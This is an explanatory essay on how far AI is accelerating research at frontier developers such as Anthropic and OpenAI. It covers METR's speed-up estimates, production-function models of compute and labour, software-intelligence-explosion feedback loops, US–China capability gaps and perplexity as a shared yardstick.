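Anthropic's 2026 statements seem to conflict with METR's. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. The Haiku card later put it at 1.7 and METR at 1.9. All four statements appeared in under three months.

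Much of this conflict arises because the two estimates compare different things, so both could be true of the same company at the same time. In August, Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, and on that definition METR's numbers also give a speedup of less than two times. METR's headline estimate compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace in an earlier period, whatever the cause of the difference.

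Some of the disagreement is about facts, however. METR read both a private version of the August report and the public one, and wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

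Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in its August assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models score so well on them that further improvement no longer shows. METR has the same problem with public models. A later post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

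The definition matters most for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

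In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company already has. The published numbers are consistent with both views, since 2 lies well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's conclusion about AI's role is probably enough to satisfy the words "plausibly attributable", which don't require much. The words "overall capabilities" are harder to satisfy, because METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. Someone who thinks that progress on vaguer work has been slower could accept all of METR's measurements and still say that Anthropic has not reached the threshold.

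The threshold does at least concern speed. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Estimates from Anthropic's staff are much higher than any of these and have risen with each model. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a comment by Hjalmar Wijk that wunan posted on the forum LessWrong. Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated. The median was 4x with Mythos Preview in March 2026. In October, users of the best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

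METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and an individual's gain does not translate into the same gain for the company. It is also unclear what people mean when they report a productivity of 12. If they mean code output, the figure may overstate their productivity. Anthropic called its own eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

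Greenblatt had proposed a stricter reading in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He imagines that each technical employee could work four hours for every hour that passes, without tiring but with no AI help. If the company would be indifferent between that and having its employees work at normal speed with AI, AI gives it a fourfold "serial labor acceleration". The definition covers everything an employee does, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing this much at the time.

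Cotra argues that doubling overall progress would require a figure of about ten in this strict sense.

A model's capability depends on training compute and on software improvements that get more out of that compute. She calculates that if each had contributed half of past progress, doubling the overall rate of progress while compute grows as before would require software progress to triple, from half the old overall rate to one and a half times it. If software had contributed two thirds, software progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast. She settles on a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

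Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and research compute does not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which means four to nine times. (This is where Tadepalli's objection applies: with more research compute, less extra labour would do.)

Finally, she argues that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes more and more labour. She estimates that after several months at the higher speed, researchers need to be about ten times as fast.

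Cotra notes that her estimate agrees well with the staff's 12, but also that it is very uncertain and could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because reasonable changes to the assumptions would give anything from four to well over ten, and the 12 comes from quick answers on Slack.

Reactions to METR's findings depended a good deal on what people had expected. Cotra called them the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, partly because the acceleration might feed on itself, which she thinks could happen very fast. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the doubling, but he was surprised that METR's own team had been. He points out that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's judgement is substantial evidence against that forecast, though its lower figure of 1.3 would just about fit. McCandlish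 said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

### A speed-up is not a lead

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. The closest data from another developer are OpenAI's figures on experiments per researcher, agent-workdays and task success, none of which measures how fast its models are improving. If OpenAI's models are also improving 1.9 times as fast as they did a year earlier, AI has not changed the two companies' relative positions.

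Even two such figures would not show which company is improving faster, because each would compare a developer with its own past. Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented developers from the first section, both speed up, Alder from 8 index points a year to 16 and Birch from 14 to 18. Alder's pace has doubled and Birch's has risen by less than a third, but Birch is still improving faster. This could matter in practice, because METR warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually low.

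A fair comparison would need each company's points per year on the same index over the same months, and would have to count the models each company keeps for its own use. Counting those models raised the estimate for Anthropic from 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider with Anthropic's internal scores but only OpenAI's public ones would probably overestimate Anthropic's advantage.

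## How do more compute and more AI labour turn into research speed?

Even without both companies' internal scores, an outsider can estimate the difference in their research speed from what each company puts into its research. People and AI agents supply ideas and code, and chips run the experiments that show which ideas work. Economists describe this kind of process with a production function, a formula for calculating output from the quantities of inputs. The formula for AI research has few terms, but researchers have measured hardly any of them well.

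### The production model

The output is growth in *software efficiency*. If a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute it needed a year ago, its software efficiency has doubled. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a formula for this that in one simple case comes to

$$g = \theta\,(L^{a}K^{1-a})^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

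where $g$ is the growth rate of software efficiency, $L$ is research labour, $K$ is compute for experiments, $A$ is the efficiency reached so far, and $\theta$ sets the units. Labour is simply the work of the human staff plus the work of the agents. The exponent $a$ is the weight of labour relative to experiments, and $\beta$ expresses how much harder improvements become once researchers have found the easy ones.

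The exponent $\lambda$ reflects the penalty for working in parallel, which arises because teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Doubling both labour and experiments doubles research speed if $\lambda$ is 1, but makes research only 1.4 times as fast if $\lambda$ is 0.5. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the penalty for AI agents is severe. In the experiments he reviews, running more agents solves many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like.

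Suppose Alder and Birch have equally good models and 500 researchers each, and Alder has 3.5 times as much compute. Birch's agents do as much work as another 500 researchers, and Alder's do as much as another 1,750. Alder then has 2.25 times Birch's labour (2,250 against 1,000) and runs 3.5 times as many experiments. With a labour weight of 0.55 and no parallel penalty ($\lambda = 1$), Alder's research is 2.7 times as fast as Birch's. With $\lambda = 0.64$, it is 1.9 times as fast.

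The weight of 0.55 comes from Ryan Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli used. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) guessed that overall research would run twice as fast once AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive. That implies nearly the same weight, though both numbers are guesses and may not be independent.

Accounting data give a wider range. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of spending should equal its weight in the formula. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which applies a similar equation to technology in general, gives labour a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for around 70% of research spending in American data. AI developers spend far more on chips than a typical laboratory does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries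 made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put labour's weight nearer 0.33. But the accounts record the work of AI agents as spending on compute, so this method will increasingly underestimate labour's weight as agents do more of the research.

### From 3.5 times the compute to 1.9 times the speed

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates research speed directly from compute. He puts a leading American developer's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart, and thinks this may mean "something like 1.9x faster research at equal capability". The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because research is hard to divide among parallel workers.

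If the speed ratio is the compute ratio raised to a single exponent, his numbers imply an exponent of

$$\frac{\ln 1.9}{\ln 3.5} \approx 0.51$$

so the advantage in speed is roughly the square root of the advantage in compute. With an exponent of 0.3, the same 3.5 gives research that is 1.5 times as fast, and with 0.8 it gives 2.7. In a year, the leader would do as much research as its rival does in about 17, 23 or 33 months, depending on which exponent is right.

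All three are defensible. The Alder example, in which agents do half of Birch's labour and there is no parallel penalty, corresponds to an exponent of 0.8. If agents did no useful research, extra chips would only add experiments, and the exponent could not exceed the weight on experiments, which is 0.45 in Greenblatt's model. As agents do more of the labour, a larger share of it grows with the number of chips, and the exponent rises towards $\lambda$. Parrack also expects a given compute advantage to produce a larger speed advantage as AI improves.

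He concludes that, whatever the exponent, if the two developers' models are equally good, the leader can match its rival's speed by using the same amount of research compute, which is 29% of what the leader has. He also suggests that the United States could set its research spending at, say, twice China's and put the rest into safety and security. A single developer with twice its rival's research compute would be 1.2, 1.4 or 1.7 times as fast under the three exponents.

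The condition "at equal capability" leaves out three effects. A leader with better agents gets more labour from each chip. A rival can learn from the leader's models and methods, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats as closing about half of the gap China would otherwise face. A rival can also rent the leader's agents. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that many people at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models under a compute deal, in which case Anthropic's better agents would also speed up a competitor.

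Faster research also does not raise a model's capability by the same factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one of several inputs.

### How much of the compute goes to research?

A developer's total compute can be a poor guide to how much it uses for research, because it also uses its chips to serve customers. Suppose Alder has 350 units of compute and Birch has 100. If Alder uses 70% of its compute for customers and Birch uses 20%, they have 105 and 80 units left for research, and Alder's advantage is 1.3 to one. If Alder uses 40% for customers and Birch uses 80%, they have 210 and 20 units left, and the advantage is 10.5 to one. The table gives Alder's research speed relative to Birch's for each of these ratios and for the original ratio of 3.5 to one.

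| Ratio of research compute | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.51 | Exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 10.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

How a company divides its compute therefore matters about as much as the exponent. Each company knows its own division exactly, but not the exponent.

National totals are an even poorer guide to research compute. A chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) shows the United States with 77% of compute capacity and China with 12%, a ratio of more than six to one, but it counts chips used for every purpose. Parrack now puts the national ratio at about nine to one. If China devoted half its compute to research and the United States matched only that amount, the two countries would have equal research compute, and he calculates that the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for deployment.

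The best public figures show how developers divide compute within research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce a released model. A March 2026 analysis found similar proportions at Chinese companies. A rival that looked only at the size of OpenAI's final runs would have missed about 90% of its research and development compute.

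Even this estimate is hard to reconcile with others. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI's figures imply nine dollars on research compute for every dollar on training compute. The two sources presumably define research and training differently, and a comparison of two developers would be badly wrong if each used its own definitions.

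The latest figure on the compute used to run research agents comes from OpenAI. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference", which means running coding models for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start of that period, but it could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to most of the total. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what developers spend on research agents, and ask companies to publish it.

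### Can labour replace experiments?

More compute has so far increased both labour and experiments. But when a developer's models improve, it gains labour without gaining chips for experiments. How much this speeds up research depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. With enough skilled labour, a team might choose its experiments so well that it needs few of them, or it might have many good ideas but too little compute to find out which ones work.

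Economists express this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero if the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as they become more interchangeable. The formula above assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. If better agents quadruple a developer's labour while its experiment compute stays the same, that formula makes research 2.1 times as fast, using Greenblatt's weights and no parallel penalty. At an elasticity of zero, research gets no faster, assuming the developer had no spare compute. The choice of elasticity matters more as labour grows. A hundredfold increase in labour makes research about 13 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, about 41 times as fast at 2.58, and no faster at zero.

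These are roughly the values that Whitfill and Wu found. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If a company buys much more compute per employee when its relative price falls, compute and labour are probably good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

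Their alternative method counts experiments instead of chips. A finding from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one, so researchers need some experiments close to the size of the frontier model. Those get more expensive as frontier models grow. Over the decade, the price of a given amount of computation fell, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Accounting for this gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the method, the same 27 observations (one per company per year) imply either that labour can readily replace compute or that it cannot replace experiments at all.

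The paper does not settle which result is right. The simpler method has somewhat better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and it did. The experiment-based result also has a serious weakness. For lack of data, the paper assumes that every company's research compute was one third of its training compute in every year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs under study. The headcounts also include product and operations staff.

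Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They propose that a developer randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get and compare the results. A much cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that the need to run experiments could slow research but does not model this.

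The experiment-based view also affects Parrack's calculation. If a developer with 3.5 times the compute trains a frontier model 3.5 times as large, each of its near-frontier experiments needs 3.5 times as much compute, so it can't run more of them than its rival. It would have a better model, but its software might not improve any faster.

### Does a lead widen by itself?

Better software also lets the same chips run more agents, which can improve the software further. If this loop is strong enough, the developer ahead will pull away from a rival with equal compute. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if AI can do all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of research effort must yield more than one doubling of software efficiency for the loop to be that strong.

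Suppose efficiency doubles in six months, so the same chips can do twice as much research, and there is no penalty for doing more research in parallel. If each doubling of effort yields two doublings of efficiency, the next three doublings of efficiency take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If it yields only half a doubling, the next two take 12 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing. If it yields exactly one, efficiency keeps doubling every six months.

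To estimate the real ratio, Forethought compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. For language models, one study found that training efficiency had doubled about every 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14), and another found that the cost of running a model of given quality had halved about every 3.6 months. Forethought settled on a doubling time of six months and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, so the loop would accelerate.

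A modest change in how fast efficiency improves can decide whether the condition is met. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff at frontier developers grows two to three times a year. If staff triples each year and efficiency doubles every six months, each doubling of effort yields 1.26 doublings of efficiency. If efficiency doubles every eight months instead, each doubling of effort yields 0.95 doublings, just short of the one required. Counting only people also ignores the growth in experiment compute, which must have contributed to past gains and would stop if the number of chips were fixed.

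Forethought answers that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. This holds for experiments of a fixed size, but Whitfill and Wu point out that better software also makes the frontier model effectively larger by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments the chips can run stays the same. If labour cannot replace those experiments, the loop accelerates only if software gets easier to improve as it improves, which they consider implausible.

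Some improvements also help only in large training runs. A developer whose compute has stopped growing would gain less from them than past progress suggests. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this weakens the case for such an explosion, but expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure their software progress every few months, and that their training runs grow too little in that time to distort the figures much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

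Until AI can do all the research, the tasks that only people can do also limit the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats research tasks as complements, so running more agents helps less and less unless AI also becomes able to do more kinds of task. Two developers could make equal efficiency gains while only one automates a human task that was holding back its research.

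Cunningham and colleagues tested the loop as it was in 2026. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, so doubling effort roughly doubles efficiency. From Epoch AI's data, they estimated that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if a model 4.5 points better at least doubles research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

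Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had no clear benefit for engineers when it came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, though with a different model, Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The authors conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, but appear to be getting stronger.

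The conclusion depends on inputs that could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. Using that figure instead of threefold would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would exceed it. But the fourfold gain applies to people's work, not to research effort as a whole. With a labour weight of 0.55, the 9% shrinks to about 5%, which is below both thresholds. The 9% is also an average over more than a year of models, so the return on the latest point may be higher.

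METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled does not refute this, because a developer can speed up as long as it keeps adding chips and staff. But The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, which somewhat weakens the view that experiments will soon hold research back. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

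If the loop is below the threshold and both developers' inputs stay fixed, better software alone gives the leader no lasting advantage. The leader has used up more of the easy ideas, so its rival gains on it. If the leader also has more compute, the capability gap widens at first, then levels off once the leader's remaining ideas are much harder than its rival's.

In practice, inputs grow as models improve, because a developer with better models earns more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this feedback loop already operates inside individual companies. It depends on sales, so a developer that keeps its best model for its own researchers gives up some of the revenue that would pay for more chips.

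## How far ahead is the leading developer?

Research speed determines how a lead will change, but today's lead is easier to estimate because anyone can test released models. It can be measured as a capability gap or a time gap, which are the vertical and horizontal distances between the leader and its rival on a chart of model scores against release dates.

### From points to months

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a roughly straight line. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year. If the best score rises by $r$ points a year, a gap of $\Delta$ points corresponds to

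$$12 \times \frac{\Delta}{r}$$

months. At a round 15 points a year, two points are about 1.6 months. If progress doubles in speed, the same two points are only 0.8 months. Conversely, a lead that stays at six months grows from 7 points to 14 when the pace doubles from 14 points a year to 28. If progress has sped up as much as METR found at Anthropic, one analyst could correctly report a widening gap in points while another correctly reported a steady one in months.

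Both methods give the same lag for Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Kimi K3 scores 157.3, and the best American model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scores 162.5. That gap of 5.2 points equals 4.4 months at 14 points a year. The first model to exceed 157.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, came out on March 5, also 4.4 months before Kimi K3. Both estimates are less precise than their agreement suggests, because Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. A score at the bottom of that range would put the model seven months behind, and a score at the top would put it less than three months behind.

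By late November the two methods gave different answers. Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174 according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. (Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*, a page comparing that model with others, gives the best score as 173. Scores change slightly as Epoch AI adds data.) Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, scored 162, according to a comment by StanislavKrym under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A gap of 12 points is about ten months at the old rate, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed 162 on April 23, only seven months before. The best score had therefore risen at about 20 points a year, so the old rate was too low. Dates are the safer guide where they are available, because they require no assumption about the rate.

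Measuring the lead in dates has a different weakness. The best score rises in steps, so a tiny change in one model's score can move the gap by weeks. In Epoch AI's August table, GPT-5.5 Pro was at 161.7, just under the 162 that Kimi K3.1 Pro later scored. On those numbers, the first American model above Kimi K3.1 Pro would be Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 4.5 months behind at its release instead of six.

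### First place among the American developers

Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record on the index, one every seven or eight weeks on average. OpenAI built ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. The lead changed companies only five times. Google held it for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days that autumn. OpenAI then led for almost six months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Individual models rarely lead for long. The longest lead was GPT-4's, which lasted about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

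We can learn little about the size of a lead from these records. In August, Anthropic's best model scored 162.5 (90% range 159.3 to 165.8) and OpenAI's scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9), a gap equivalent to about three weeks. Some sources of error affect both models alike, so the order is a little more certain than the overlap between the ranges suggests, but naming a leader that month was still close to guessing.

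The time gap is also an odd measure when two companies are this close. Anthropic first exceeded 161.7 on June 9, so by early August it had a time gap of nearly two months over OpenAI, even though OpenAI had reached that score in April, about six weeks before Anthropic did. The gap grows by a day every day until the rival releases something better, so between close competitors it mostly reflects which one released a model most recently.

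Google's case is more extreme. Its best model in the August table, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 154.6, which OpenAI had passed the previous December. On paper, that put Google nearly eight months behind, further than Moonshot. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on a different scale, the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, before Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it. In August, Google could probably already build better models than it had released, though it may instead have made up eight months of research in three.

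In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53 on Artificial Analysis's index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Within about three months, Google took the lead and then Anthropic did. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, but the rise from 53 does not measure progress because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between.

### Chinese and open-weight models

The gaps between countries are larger and better studied, and so is the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

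Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on pressing global problems, puts the gap at six and a half months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range of three to six months. The gap for individual models varies more than these averages suggest. For each Chinese model, the table shows how many months earlier the first American model with a higher score came out, based on scores from Epoch AI's August table.

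| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model above it | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 |
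| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

A national gap compares the leading American company with the leading Chinese one, so most individual rivals are further behind than the national figure. For example, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out in the same week, but one was five months behind the leading American model and the other was eight and a half months behind.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested leading Chinese open-weight models and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated the gap at six to ten months. A joint American and British assessment put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind the best American models in cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire told the Council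 on Foreign Relations, although Moonshot claimed the model was comparable to them. Kimi K3's lag on the general index is somewhat smaller, at 4.4 months. Each figure is within the other's margin of error, but a model may also lag more in one skill than in another.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons instead and estimated a gap between open and closed models of 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's four. Mozilla also found that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. If both rates continued, open models would take the lead in about eleven months. That is hard to believe, because open-model developers learn a good deal from the closed models they are trying to match, as described below. Mozilla campaigns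 for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

The gap almost disappears on Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. War on the Rocks, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts the American lead there at 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023. Kimi K3 entered Arena's coding ranking in first place. But if both answers to an ordinary question are good, a voter has little reason to prefer the stronger model, so votes become less informative as models improve. Benchmark scores may also understate the gap, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively.

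Most evidence since the summer suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models has widened. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on that index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as the United States cuts off access to rented chips and American developers make their models harder to copy. That figure is a projection, and the measured gap on Epoch AI's index was still about seven months.

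### Models that outsiders have not tested

All these gaps depend on release dates. If the leader keeps a new model to itself for $d_L$ months before releasing it and the rival waits $d_R$ months, then

$$\text{true time gap} = \text{gap by release dates} + d_L - d_R$$

ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months before release, while evidence suggests that Chinese developers rush theirs out. It adds two months to the American lead to account for this, which would raise a seven-month gap to about nine. The two months are a personal estimate, and the right correction presumably changes with every model.

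Only the difference between the two companies' release delays matters, so when both are American the correction could have either sign, and it could easily be larger than the gap it corrects. If Anthropic held a model for three months, OpenAI held an equally good one for one month, and both models came out on the same day, the companies would look level but Anthropic would be two months ahead. Long delays do happen. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered an unreleased model whose training had finished in July. With a three-week gap between their public models, either company could therefore be well ahead internally.

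### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text. The measurement does not require a model to be on sale and applies to base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn them into products. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither the post nor early coverage mentioned another developer agreeing to the proposal.

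A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To get the log-perplexity, one takes the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the token that actually followed and averages over the $N$ tokens of the text:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^{\ell}$, and lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

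OpenAI measured its models on samples of its own internal code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), and the company has now reached scores below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% at a score of 0.76. Pachocki writes that a model began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics at 0.76. He expects further new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

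He argues that benchmarks fall out of use while research teams have tracked perplexity for years, and that better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities. The measure also works regardless of how much of the research AI did. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better. OpenAI's chart shows a steep improvement in 2026. The company attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

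Perplexity hardly reflects progress made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason at length, as Pachocki acknowledges. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity scores. On Epoch AI's index, they score 126 and 153. Two developers could therefore match each other on perplexity and still be 27 index points apart, which is about two years of progress at the recent rate. Perplexity might still be a good warning of jumps to come, since later training can achieve more with a better base model.

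Comparing two developers would first require testing their models on the same text, which neither developer's models had trained on. OpenAI's internal code is a poor choice because a company's models may be better at predicting code written in that company's style. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also mentions differences in the developers' training data and tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens.

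Tokenisers matter because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose Alder's tokeniser cuts a file of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and its model scores 0.80, while Birch's cuts the file into 200 longer tokens and its model scores 0.95. Alder looks better. But Alder's total over the whole file is 250 × 0.80 = 200, and Birch's is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so Birch's model predicted the file better. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total by the number of bytes instead, which gives *bits per byte*. (Converted from natural logarithms to bits, Alder has 0.289 and Birch 0.274.)

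Microsoft has made the only direct comparison so far. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, using the same tokeniser, and got 0.819. Suleyman described this as roughly similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. If that was OpenAI's first model at this level, Microsoft's base model was about four and a half months behind by release dates. OpenAI probably finished pretraining its model well before July, so the gap between the base models could be longer.

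A difference in perplexity is hard to convert into any other measure because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of any text is unpredictable, which sets a floor, and scores improve more slowly as they approach it. An improvement from 0.80 to 0.75 removes a sixth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.5, but half if it is 0.7. Measuring the lead in time would again avoid this problem, but each developer would have to publish its history, as OpenAI did.

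There are also doubts about OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the early scores may use a different tokeniser from the later ones. He also says that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score does not prove accuracy. Anthropic had published nothing comparable. Mowshowitz urges it to do so, but thinks securities law may make that difficult until December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

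### How much of the gap does copying close?

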